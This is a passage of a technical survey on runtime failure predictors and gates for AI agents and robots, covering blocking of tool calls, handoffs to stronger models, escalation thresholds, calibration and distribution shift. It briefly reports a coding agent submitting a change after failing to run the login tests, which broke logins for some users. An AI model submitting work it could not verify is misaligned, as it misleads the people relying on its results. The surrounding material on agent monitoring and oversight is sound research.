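| Blocked | 151 | 111 | 262 |
| Let through | 59 | 679 | 738 |
| All | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

About 58% of the blocks are correct (151 of 262). On DA-Code, where fewer actions fail, the same calculation gives 41%, so most blocks there stop an action that would have worked. Grotov and Malykh also report that 67% or 68% of flagged actions fail when the predictor catches 80% of failures. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the table, and the two authors may have calculated them on a sample with a much larger share of failures.

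Of the actions let through, 8% fail, but the overall error rate with the gate was 15%. The replacement actions probably account for the difference. If each blocked action had one replacement and the other rates stayed the same, about 91 of the 262 replacements (35%) would fail. That is lower than the blocked actions' 58%, but much higher than the agent's usual 21%.

The drop in solved tasks may be partly due to chance. Each figure comes from a single run, and if both runs cover 500 tasks, chance alone would produce a gap of five points or more about one time in nine. If the whole drop is real, it nearly cancels the token savings on SWE-Bench Verified, where tokens per solved task fall by only about 4%. On DA-Code they fall by about 18%.

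Preventing errors in single steps doesn't necessarily help an agent complete its task, because many errors are harmless or even useful. An agent fixing a bug often starts by writing a script that reproduces it. The script is supposed to crash, but the researchers count the crash as a failure, so a gate that blocks the script keeps the agent from getting the evidence it needs. *ANTE* (2026), which trains coding agents to forecast the results of their commands, describes a run in which the agent broke two tests at step 30, undid the change at step 41 and went on to solve the task.

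Commands can also ruin the task without causing errors. In another run from *ANTE*, the agent's change passed every test written for the issue but broke the login system for some users. The agent had tried to run the login tests and failed because of a missing module and wrong settings, but it submitted the change anyway. Blocking those attempts would have reduced the error count without revealing the damage.

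The interruption can do harm as well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe the net effect with a short formula. If a share *f* of tasks fail without the gate, and the gate rescues a share $\rho$ of these but spoils a share $\delta$ of the tasks that would have succeeded, then

$$\text{change in success rate} = f\rho - (1-f)\,\delta .$$

For Grotov and Malykh's agent, *f* is 0.51 and the change is −0.05. If the gate rescued 10% of the failing tasks, it must have spoiled about 21% of the others. To break even, it could have spoiled no more than 10.4%.

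Vasudev and colleagues trained a small model to predict, after each step, whether an agent would fail its task. When the predicted failure probability passed 60%, the software either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or added a warning. The predictor's AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 steps, although these came from only 21 tasks. On HotpotQA, MiniMax-M2.1's success rate still fell from 64% to 38.5% in the best of four setups, while GLM-4.7's stayed at 70.3% in its best setup. The agents nearly always fail ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, so interventions there can disrupt few successful runs. One type of warning raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate on these tasks from 5.8% to 8.6%.

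The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would add only four to eight percentage points, because agents often can't use a correction in the middle of a run. They recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the gate to estimate $\rho$ and $\delta$ before deployment. When success is rare, the estimate of $\delta$ is rough because it depends on the few tasks that succeed.

### When ranking is enough

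Grotov and Malykh call their output a failure-likelihood score because they have not fully calibrated it, and they point out that their gate needs only the ranking. If a map *g* is strictly increasing, a score *s* is above a cut-off *t* exactly when *g*(*s*) is above *g*(*t*). The gate therefore blocks the same actions before and after calibration, as long as the engineer converts the cut-off too. With one cut-off tuned on recorded outcomes, calibration changes nothing. (Isotonic regression is a partial exception because it creates ties.)

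Rescaling the scores but keeping the same threshold changes how often the gate intervenes. Vasudev and colleagues used temperature scaling with *T* = 8.81 for GLM-4.7 and kept the 60% threshold. A scaled probability of 60% corresponds to a raw probability of 97%, so the gate intervened only at much higher raw scores, and interventions fell by 71%. Raising the threshold on the raw scores to 97% would have had the same effect.

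Calibration alone isn't enough for a gate, as Grotov and Malykh's own figures show. They measured the following on 32,585 tool calls from SWE-rebench, the collection they had used for training, but from runs they had held out:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.008 | 0.129 | 0.50 |
| Small model without training | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.63 |
| Small model trained on the agent's text | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.79 |

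Ranking the three forecasts by ECE reverses their ranking by usefulness. The constant forecast has the lowest ECE but is useless for gating. The trained model has three times the ECE, but it is the only one that noticeably improves on the constant's Brier score.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) builds a gate entirely on ranks. A small open model operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse, and the gate can hand the task to Claude Opus 5 for the rest of the run. The score is the squared distance between the small model's internal state and its average state in earlier successful runs, minus the squared distance to its average state in earlier failed runs, adjusted for how much the states normally vary. A high score means the current state looks more like past failures.

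The researchers set the thresholds from an *escalation budget*, the share of tasks they are willing to hand over. They chose 25% before the first action and 50% in total, so the gate must hand over a third of the remaining 75% during the run. With 99 reference tasks, the first threshold is the score that about 25 of them exceed. For the second, the researchers take the highest score from each of the other 74 runs and pick the value that about 25 of those scores exceed. They use the highest score because a single step above the threshold triggers a handover.

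On 262 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B alone solved 37.4%, and Opus alone solved 72.9% at $0.51 per task. The full system solved 73.7% at $0.41 per task. Handing over the same share of tasks at random solved 61.7%. However, the full system also lets the small model monitor Opus and make it reconsider some actions. Without that monitoring, the system solved 67.9%, which is the fairer comparison with random handovers.

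These gains came from a score that predicted failure only modestly well. Its AUROCs for predicting failure during a run were 0.61 and 0.58 for the two models with published runtime figures.

A budget makes sense when capacity is the limit, for example when a team of reviewers can handle only 100 cases a day. The team should then get the 100 cases where its review helps most. Wang and colleagues prove that their initial gate picks these cases if the benefit of a handover never falls as the score rises. That condition does not hold if the stronger model also fails on the hardest tasks. The four small models they tested handed over between 43% and 64% of tasks instead of the budgeted 50%. Sampling error from 99 reference tasks and 262 test tasks would explain a gap of only about six percentage points.

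A budget also can't tell the engineer whether a handover is worth its price. If the small model improved until it failed on only 5% of tasks, a gate with newly fitted thresholds would still hand over half of them. To compare the benefit with the cost, the engineer needs a probability, and the score can supply one under certain assumptions. If the internal states of successful and failed runs follow bell curves with the same spread, a score *u* implies a failure probability *p* with

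$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{u}{2} + \ln\frac{f}{1-f} ,$$

where *f* is again the share of tasks that fail. With *f* = 63%, a score of zero means a 63% chance of failure and a score of −2 means 38%. The researchers use this result to justify the ranking, and they don't test the probabilities.

### When the gate needs probabilities

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) take the opposite position in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, arguing that a safety decision can rely on a risk score only if the score has a definite meaning, such as a 70% chance of collision. This is too strong as a general rule, since LEASH works without such a score, but it fits their own system much better.

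Their robot considers 16 possible movements at a time. For each one, the software forecasts the chances of a collision, getting stuck and failing, along with the expected progress. The robot then makes the movement with the best weighted total of these numbers among those that pass a separate set of fixed safety rules. If every collision forecast were twice the true probability, the forecasts would still rank the movements correctly by collision risk, but collisions would count double in the total, and the robot might choose a different movement.

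Training with a penalty for miscalibration cut the ECE of the collision forecasts from 0.14 to 0.04 and barely changed the AUROC (0.87 to 0.88). Removing the penalty lowered the robot's success rate in simulation by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error for 600 attempts. Zhong and colleagues therefore have a good argument for calibration when a gate combines several scores, but little evidence that calibration improved their robot's decisions.

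The same need arises when some actions can do more harm than others. A coding agent can usually retry a failed search, but it can't undo a command that deletes the only copy of a file. *CASEL* (2026) simulates an agent whose actions are 58% read-only, 28% reversible and 14% irreversible. Its gate calibrates a failure score by isotonic regression on 40,000 simulated actions and combines the result with an estimate of each action's consequences.

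An action with a 30% chance of failing and doing $10 of damage has an expected loss of $3. An action with a 5% chance of failing and doing $100 of damage has an expected loss of $5, so it needs a check more urgently. If the gate used the squares of these probabilities, 0.09 and 0.0025, the actions would still be ranked in the same order by failure risk. But multiplying the squares by the damage gives 0.90 and 0.25, so the gate would check the wrong action first. An engineer could avoid probabilities by tuning a separate cut-off for each level of damage, but that requires recorded failures at every level and must be repeated whenever the costs change.

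An engineer can state the error rate at one fixed cut-off without a calibration map by counting the errors among accepted actions, as with the question-answering gates. But estimating the failure probability of a particular action, or the error rate at an untested cut-off, requires probabilities calibrated for the conditions where the gate will run. Grotov and Malykh measured their ECE of 0.024 on data where 15% of tool calls failed, but 21% failed on SWE-Bench Verified. If the average forecast stayed at 15% there, it would be six percentage points too low, and the ECE would be at least 0.06.

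## Long agent runs: from step confidence to task failure

The gate for coding agents estimated the chance that the next tool call would return an error, but the user cares whether the whole task succeeds. Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the task's success probability only if the steps succeed or fail independently. For example, a task with ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time would succeed 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Calibrating the step probabilities doesn't make the steps independent.

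### Why step probabilities don't multiply

Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to prove that calibrated step confidences don't determine how often a task succeeds. An agent has two steps, both of which must succeed, and one fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

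For two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes,

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855. The failure probability is therefore 14.5%, whereas multiplying $p_1$ and $p_2$ would imply 19%. A gate with a 15% threshold would stop the run needlessly if it used the product.

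Multiplication does work if each step's success probability is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. In this example the second step succeeds 95% of the time when the first has succeeded, so the probability that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. But estimating these conditional probabilities requires runs with no errors so far, and such runs become scarce at later steps. If 10% of the error-free runs fail at each step, only about 120 of 1,000 are left after 20 steps.

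An agent's step errors are likely to be positively correlated, because a misread file can spoil every step that depends on it. Lin and colleagues measured this correlation in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, counting a step as successful if it didn't take the agent further from the goal. For one model, multiplying the step success rates implied that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without an error, but 62% actually did.

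Multiplying an agent's stated step confidences adds another error, often larger than the one from ignoring correlation between steps and in the opposite direction. In 150 chains, each of four mathematics problems answered in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 84%. The product of the actual accuracies was 37%, and the model got 42% of the chains entirely right. Overconfidence therefore raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, and ignoring correlation lowered it by 5.

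### When a failed step can be repaired

In all these products, one failed step ruins the task, but many agents can retry. If a task has ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, 35% of runs succeed without retries. If the agent notices every failure and gets one independent second attempt at each failed step, each step succeeds 99% of the time and 90% of runs succeed.

Real repairs are less effective. In ALFWorld, Lin and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent moved away from the goal at least once. The agent later made up the lost ground in about 60% of these runs, but only 8 to 10% of them succeeded, depending on the model. They attribute the failures to the steps used to recover, since each run was limited to 50. Task difficulty could also explain part of this, because harder tasks cause both more errors and more failures.

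One could instead call a step successful if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. The product rule then holds by definition, but nobody can observe that label during a run, and estimating it is as hard as predicting the task's outcome.

### Calibration at checkpoints

The alternative is to predict the final outcome directly and check the prediction at every step. At step *t*, the engineer groups all the runs that reach that step by their predicted chance of completing the task. The predictions at that step are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs given a 70% chance eventually succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also predicts the final outcome, because a long task usually has many valid routes and it is often unclear whether a single step was correct.

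This definition requires only final outcomes and no assumption about repairs. An engineer can test any forecast this way, including one from Holistic Trajectory Calibration if it is fitted to partial runs. As with the warehouse robot, the engineer records the runs with the gate switched off.

Lin and colleagues also propose a summary measure, *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary ECE over all steps of all runs. It is easy to compute but can hide errors that change direction during a run. They had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions from HotpotQA, with at most six steps each, and state its chance of success at every step. The gaps below are stated minus actual success, in percentage points, calculated before rounding:

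| Step | Runs | Stated success | Actual success | Gap | Gap after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

Isotonic regression on all the steps pooled together cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but the model stayed as overconfident as before at steps 4 to 6, which account for only 99 of the 954 checkpoints. An engineer who saw only the pooled figure would trust the gate in the runs that were going badly.

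The same late overconfidence appeared in all four models:

| Model | Task | Step limit | Tasks solved | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 6 | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 6 | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 50 | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 50 | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints, but the ALFWorld gaps come from hundreds of long runs. In ALFWorld, the models' confidence in single steps was too low throughout, while their forecasts for the whole task became far too high. Each score therefore has to be checked separately.

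Lin and colleagues compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts had a slightly higher AUROC than the baseline (0.59 against 0.56), a difference that chance could explain, and a worse TC-ECE. Gemini's forecasts had a clearly higher AUROC than the baseline but were much less well calibrated. On ALFWorld, the baseline did better on every measure, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's.

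The baseline is less useful to a gate than these figures suggest, because it gives all runs at step 20 the same forecast and so can't pick out the ones to stop. Its AUROC is high because failing runs last longer, as they did with the robot arms. Llama's very low AUROC may have the same cause. The model's average stated chance of success rose from about 60% in the first ten steps to over 83% in the last ten, when at least 83% of the remaining runs were failing.

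Differences in task difficulty can also raise the AUROC, as they probably did in the pooled results for Holistic Trajectory Calibration. Qwen3.5-9B solved 97% of the easiest type of household task and 13.5% of the hardest. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that reported results may reflect such differences rather than events during a run. Knowing a task's difficulty can help decide whether to attempt it, but a gate that acts halfway through a run needs to distinguish between runs of the same task at the same step.

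### The riskier run can be the worse place to intervene

Even a perfectly calibrated failure probability describes only what happens if the agent carries on. A gate also needs to know what would happen if it intervened. Suppose two runs can each be handed to a stronger model:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability if the agent continues | 90% | 60% |
| Failure probability after a handoff | 88% | 15% |
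| Reduction | 2 points | 45 points |

In run A, the agent has deleted the only copy of a file that the task needs, so handing the run to the stronger model would do little good. In run B, the agent is searching in the wrong place but has done no damage. If a failure is 20 times as bad as a handoff, only run B is worth handing over. But a gate that hands over every run with a failure probability above 70% would hand over run A and not run B.

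This is the rule for a fallible fallback, $p - r > c_l/c_w$, except that the fallback's error rate *r* now depends on what the agent has already done. In long runs, the benefit of a handoff often doesn't grow with the risk, so a threshold on *p* alone isn't enough.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting, which counted as better than failing. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Points where handing over was best were mixed with points where quitting was best across the whole range of scores. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

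Changing what the score predicts did improve them. With the same inputs and the same kind of model, training on the value of a handoff instead of on failure reduced the average loss, compared with the best option in hindsight, from 0.51 to 0.09. They then ran a live test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the fallback:

| Rule | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure is likely | 48% | 37% |
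| Choose the option with the best predicted result | 35% | 45% |
| Hand over every task | 100% | 40% |

The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much came from quitting at better times. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the only intervention was having the same model check its own work, the improvement was small. Producing the training data also took about twice the resources. The method needs an environment that software can return to an earlier state, which isn't possible once a run has sent an email to a real customer.

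Labels from such experiments can be unreliable too. When Zhang and colleagues repeated some of their ALFWorld trials five times, the best option changed at only 4% of the points. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a similar study of agents that use tools, the best option changed at 345 of 725 points over three rounds of labelling. Intervening continuously also lowered the agents' scores in that study. Scores improved only with a rule that returned control to the agent once the gate had made the same choice three times.

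Timing accounts for some of the harm. In the HotpotQA experiments by Vasudev and colleagues, nearly all the runs that interventions spoiled were interrupted in the first two steps, when the agent would have succeeded immediately. Qwen-3-8B solved 57% of the questions without a gate and 51% with their failure predictor. Random interventions at the same rate gave 49%, and allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%.

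### Escalation as an optimal stopping problem

Waiting gives a gate more evidence, but it uses computing time and may allow more damage. Shaikh treats this as an *optimal stopping* problem, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses whether to act now or make another observation. A weak model produces an answer in *T* steps, each with a penalty *k*. After every step, the gate updates its failure probability *p* and can escalate, which ends the weak model's work.

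If the only choices were to escalate now or let the weak model finish, the gate should escalate when

$$p > r + \frac{c_l-(T-t)k}{c_w} ,$$

because escalating at step *t* saves the cost of the remaining steps. In Shaikh's simulation, *T* = 40, *r* = 0.1, $c_w$ = 1, $c_l$ = 0.15 and *k* = 0.002. The threshold is 17% at the first step and 25% at the last. The weak model fails 40% of the time, so this rule escalates most queries after a single step.

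The rule ignores a third choice, which is to take one more step and then decide. To include it, the software works backwards from the end. Let $V_t(p)$ be the lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards. At the last step it is the smaller of $c_l + c_w r$ (escalate) and $c_w p$ (keep the answer). Before that,

$$V_t(p) = \min\{\,c_l + c_w r,\;\; k + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(p_{t+1})]\,\} .$$

The best threshold changes during a run because escalating early saves the remaining steps, while waiting may show that the weak model is doing well. With *k* = 0.002, each step adds so little loss that the gate should escalate early only if the probability of failure is at least about 98%. The threshold falls slowly to 92% and then drops to 25% at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. With *k* = 0.02, the gate should escalate at any point in the first 20 steps, whatever *p* is, because finishing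 would add a loss of at least 0.40, compared with 0.25 for escalating, including the stronger model's errors. The threshold then rises to about 80% near step 37 before falling again.

With this schedule, the simulated cascade reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the simpler rule, and used less computing. But a constant threshold tuned on the same simulation reached 95.8% with the same amount of computing, so varying the threshold added very little.

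The calculation assumes that the final outcome is fixed from the start and that, given this outcome, the signals at successive steps are independent and follow the same distribution. Each signal then multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Suppose the odds of success are 1.5 to 1 (a 60% chance) and a warning sign is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. Five warnings divide the odds by 32, which leaves a 4% chance of success. If all five come from the same confusing sentence, they should count only once, which leaves a 43% chance. The assumption also fails when an agent makes a fatal mistake halfway through, because its signals before the mistake may look like those of a successful run.

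Shaikh's experiment on real models used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the schedule. A small coding model solved 62% of 257 programming tasks, and a larger one solved 81%. Escalating during generation solved 75% with about as many tokens as the small model alone, although the larger model's tokens cost more. The larger model solved only 56% of the tasks that the small one failed, so *r* was much higher where escalation was most needed.

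The simulation also keeps *r* constant over time, whereas a long agent run can become harder to rescue with every step, and useful evidence of failure may not appear until late in the run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted failure poorly early in a run and much better towards the end, regardless of how the agents were asked for it. Halfway through, the agents put their chance of success at 77% on average, but 31% of the runs succeeded.

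*TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) trains a method to decide when a cheaper model should hand over a task, using examples in which a teacher marked a range of suitable steps. The method solved 159 of 274 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 137 for a handoff at a fixed step, at a similar cost. Handoffs at the marked steps often rescued tasks that the cheaper model had failed, but handoffs at nearby steps could work just as well.

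## Camera-guided aircraft taxiing: when conditions leave the calibration data

Every calibration method so far assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones. For a machine that steers by camera, a change in the weather can break this assumption.

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway at about five meters per second. A neural network used the camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and the error in its heading. They had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In 20 runs, they simulated rain starting after 20 seconds. The estimates went wrong immediately, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

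### Keeping a safe stop within reach

The researchers first set an error bound for normal conditions of 1.3 meters for position and 7 degrees for heading. An error beyond this bound counts as a failure that the gate has to catch, even if the aircraft is still on the runway. A wider bound would mean fewer stops, but the aircraft would have to taxi more cautiously to allow for larger errors.

The fallback is to brake to a standstill, which requires only the speed sensor. But an aircraft that is near the edge and pointing outward can roll off the runway while braking. The controller therefore uses *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Each time, it computes one plan for continuing and another for stopping. Both begin with the same step, and the stopping plan must keep the aircraft on the runway for every estimation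 error within the bound. If the gate raises an alarm at the next step, the software follows the stopping plan it made while the estimates were still good.

Suppose the aircraft takes three seconds to brake and rolls 7.5 meters in that time. If its heading is 7 degrees off, it drifts 0.9 meters sideways, and its position estimate may already be wrong by 1.3 meters. The edge is 6 meters from the center line, so an aircraft that appears to be pointing straight ahead must stay within about 3.8 meters of the line.

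Sinha and colleagues also simulated a drone that has to cross a busy road and lands if its camera fails. When the software planned the landing only after the failure, the drone landed on the road. With their controller, the drone slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing safely on the other side.

### Calibrating the detector

The gate's score is the reconstruction error of an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on images from the same clear mornings, so it tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly. To calibrate the gate, they recorded 100 runs in which the software had access to the true position and stopped the aircraft as soon as the perception network's error exceeded the bound. They kept the score at the moment of stopping from each run that exceeded the bound.

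About a third of the runs had bad weather, so suppose there were 33 of these scores. As with the threshold set from failed robot runs, a 5% limit on missed errors puts the cut-off at the lowest of the 33. With fewer than 19 scores, the gate would have to stop every run. An alarm before the error exceeds the bound also keeps the aircraft safe, so the guarantee depends only on the score when the error exceeds the bound, and the similarity between successive images doesn't affect it.

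In 900 test runs, the missed-failure rate stayed below the limit at every setting, with almost no false alarms even at a limit of 5%. At a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those the gate stopped would otherwise have left it. The other stops were unnecessary, probably because a large estimation error doesn't always take the aircraft off the runway. The design has no rule for resuming after a stop.

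As with KnowNo, a poor score makes the gate intervene more often but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the speed sensor always works, that disturbances stay within known limits and that a safe stop is possible at the start. For nonlinear systems, the software checks a sample of possible errors instead of all of them, so the proof applies only approximately.

The guarantee also weakens if conditions change after calibration. Sinha and colleagues prove that the limit on missed failures then rises by at most the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probabilities under the old and new conditions. If this distance is 0.3, a 5% limit becomes 35%. In practice, nobody can calculate a tight bound on the distance without further assumptions. The simulations didn't test this, because the calibration and test runs had the same mix of rain, snow,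 darkness and other disturbances. The network wasn't trained on rain, but the calibration data included it. Neither dataset included fog, so the 5% limit wouldn't apply there.

### How a calibration map breaks

A calibration map becomes wrong when the failure rate at a given score changes. If only the mix of scores changes, the map stays correct, but the gate's results still change.

Suppose the warehouse robot keeps its map, with failure probabilities of 2%, 10% and 40%, and its threshold of 25%. Before the holidays, it handles more oddly shaped parcels, which get higher scores. Later its gripper wears out, so parcels with the same score fail more often. These are the results for 1,000 parcels:

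| Conditions | Low score | Middle score | High score | Alarms | Accepted failures | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 600 at 2% | 300 at 10% | 100 at 40% | 100 | 42 | 4.7% |
| Odd parcels | 300 at 2% | 400 at 10% | 300 at 40% | 300 | 46 | 6.6% |
| Worn gripper | 600 at 6% | 300 at 30% | 100 at 60% | 100 | 126 | 14.0% |
| Both | 300 at 6% | 400 at 30% | 300 at 60% | 300 | 138 | 19.7% |

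With odd parcels, the gate still makes the right decision at every score, but the human worker gets three times as many parcels, and the error rate among accepted parcels is no longer below 5%. With a worn gripper, the map from scores to failure probabilities is wrong, so the gate accepts the middle group even though 30% of it now fails.

The map can also become wrong when the mix of inputs changes, because different kinds of input can receive the same score. Suppose half of an aircraft's high scores come from rain, where 60% of runs fail, and half from darkness, where 20% fail. The map gives all of them a failure probability of 40%. In a season when 90% of high scores come from rain and the rest from darkness, the true rate is 56%, even though the failure rate in each condition has not changed.

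### Reweighting and separate maps

*Reweighting* corrects this by weighting each calibration case by the share of cases of its kind in the new conditions divided by their share in the old ones. Rain gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and darkness 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the calibration set has 50 high-score runs of each kind, with 30 failures in rain and 10 in darkness, the weighted failure count is 30 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 56 out of a weighted total of 100, which gives the correct rate of 56%.

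Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, so the 100 weighted runs here are about as informative as 61 unweighted ones. The engineer also has to know how the conditions have changed, and reweighting can't account for fog if the calibration set contains no foggy runs. The weighted estimate will also be wrong if the failure rate in rain rises above what it was when the calibration runs were collected.

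A similar correction works when the failure rate changes but the distribution of scores among failures, and among successes, stays the same. The engineer multiplies the forecast odds by the event's new odds and divides by its old odds. In the highway example, the odds of a lane change fell from 2 to about 0.053, so the forecast odds fell from 9 (90%) to 9 × 0.053/2 ≈ 0.24 (19%).

Alternatively, the engineer can fit a separate map or threshold for each condition, which requires more data, as already described for languages and topics. Sinha and colleagues simulated seven kinds of disturbance. Setting a separate 5% limit for each kind would require at least 19 runs with an excessive error for each, or 133 in total. If only a third of runs have a disturbance, that means about 400 runs instead of 100. The gate also has to detect the condition, possibly from the same camera that the weather has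 affected. SAFECAST instead pools altered scenes in one calibration set, so its protection holds only on average over that mixture.

### Detecting a shift

Engineers can also check for a shift before they trust the map. The simplest test compares recent scores with those in the calibration set. If 10% of the robot's parcels had high scores during calibration and 30 of the latest 100 do, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. This test needs no outcomes, but it can't detect the worn gripper, which makes the map wrong without changing the scores. It also flags the odd parcels, even though the map is still correct for them.

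Detecting the worn gripper requires observing outcomes. If 9 of 30 parcels in the middle group fail instead of the expected 3, that many failures would occur by chance only about once in 500 times. But by then the robot has dropped nine parcels. There are also no robot outcomes for the high group, because a human moves those parcels.

A more targeted approach is to monitor the conditions that safety depends on. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) first prove that a controller is safe under stated assumptions. While the system runs, one monitor estimates the probability that the system's state is within the range covered by the proof, and another estimates the probability that the system moves as the model predicts. The researchers fit a Platt curve to each monitor and then combine the two probabilities. Multiplying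 them is simplest, but it makes the gate too cautious if a single event, such as a storm, can break both assumptions. Correlated errors in an agent's steps cause the same problem.

They tested this on a simulated car that needs momentum to climb a hill, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 meters from a pipeline. The table gives the results for predicting safety:

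| Predictor | Car, ECE | Car, AUROC | Vehicle, ECE | Vehicle, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.111 | 0.80 |
| Motion monitor | 0.241 | 0.67 | 0.239 | 0.66 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.78 | 0.107 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.74 | 0.188 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.76 | 0.079 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.328 | 0.76 | 0.140 | 0.92 |

The product was better than either monitor alone on both measures. The last two methods also need recordings of both monitors running together. Bayesian updating ranked the vehicle's runs best but was the worst calibrated for the car. A broken assumption was a strong warning, since the car then reached the top only 18% of the time and the vehicle stayed in range only 6% of the time.

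Penalizing overconfidence when fitting the Platt curves can make a gate more cautious. For the vehicle, this stopped the product from overstating safety in any bin, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the largest overstatement stayed at about 18 percentage points. Ruchkin and colleagues fitted and tested the monitors on random halves of the same recordings, so they didn't test whether the Platt curves stay calibrated when conditions shift.

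### Adjusting the gate as outcomes arrive

If outcomes arrive soon after each decision, the gate can adjust its threshold without a model of how conditions are changing. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proposed the update rule

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\varepsilon - \ell_t) ,$$

where $\lambda_t$ measures how permissive the gate is, $\varepsilon$ is the target for the average loss, $\ell_t$ is the latest loss (between 0 and 1) and $\eta$ is the step size.

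Suppose the gate accepts failure probabilities up to a threshold $\lambda$, which starts at 0.25. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.1, a failure has a loss of 1 and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.095. Any other result raises it by 0.005.

| Step | Threshold | Outcome | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | Success | 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.255 | Failure | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.160 | Success | 0.165 |
| 4 | 0.165 | Failure | 0.070 |
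| 5 | 0.070 | Success | 0.075 |

It takes 19 steps without a failure to make up for one failure, so the threshold stays level in the long run only if 5% of steps fail. Lekeufack and colleagues prove that after *t* steps,

$$\text{average loss} \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t} .$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is a setting strict enough to keep the average loss over *K* steps at or below the target. The result holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses, but only if such a setting exists, which for a gate means the fallback has to work.

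If a threshold of zero stops every case and the fallback works immediately, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is 0 and *K* is 1. The last term is then 3.5/*t*, so the bound allows up to four failures in the first 10 steps, eight in the first 100 and 53 in the first 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, the gate could let through 27 failures in a row before its threshold fell below zero. A large step size avoids this, but a single failure may then make the gate stop every case.

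The threshold also rises while the gate is stopping every case, because stopped cases produce no losses. The gate therefore eventually reopens without any evidence that conditions have improved. If it rained forever and every accepted run left the runway, the gate would still let through about one run in 20, and the long-run average loss would be on target.

In one experiment, Lekeufack and colleagues used video of pedestrians to simulate a robot crossing a crowded area. The update rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at 2 meters or more. With the smallest step size, the average was 3.3 meters, but the robot still collided with someone. With the three larger step sizes, it crossed safely in 16 to 17 seconds. This was only one scene, so it doesn't show which step size would work elsewhere. A long-run average suits another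 of their simulations better, in which the rule adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps below 5%. A failed grasp does little harm, so a few early ones are acceptable.

### Predicting safety from images

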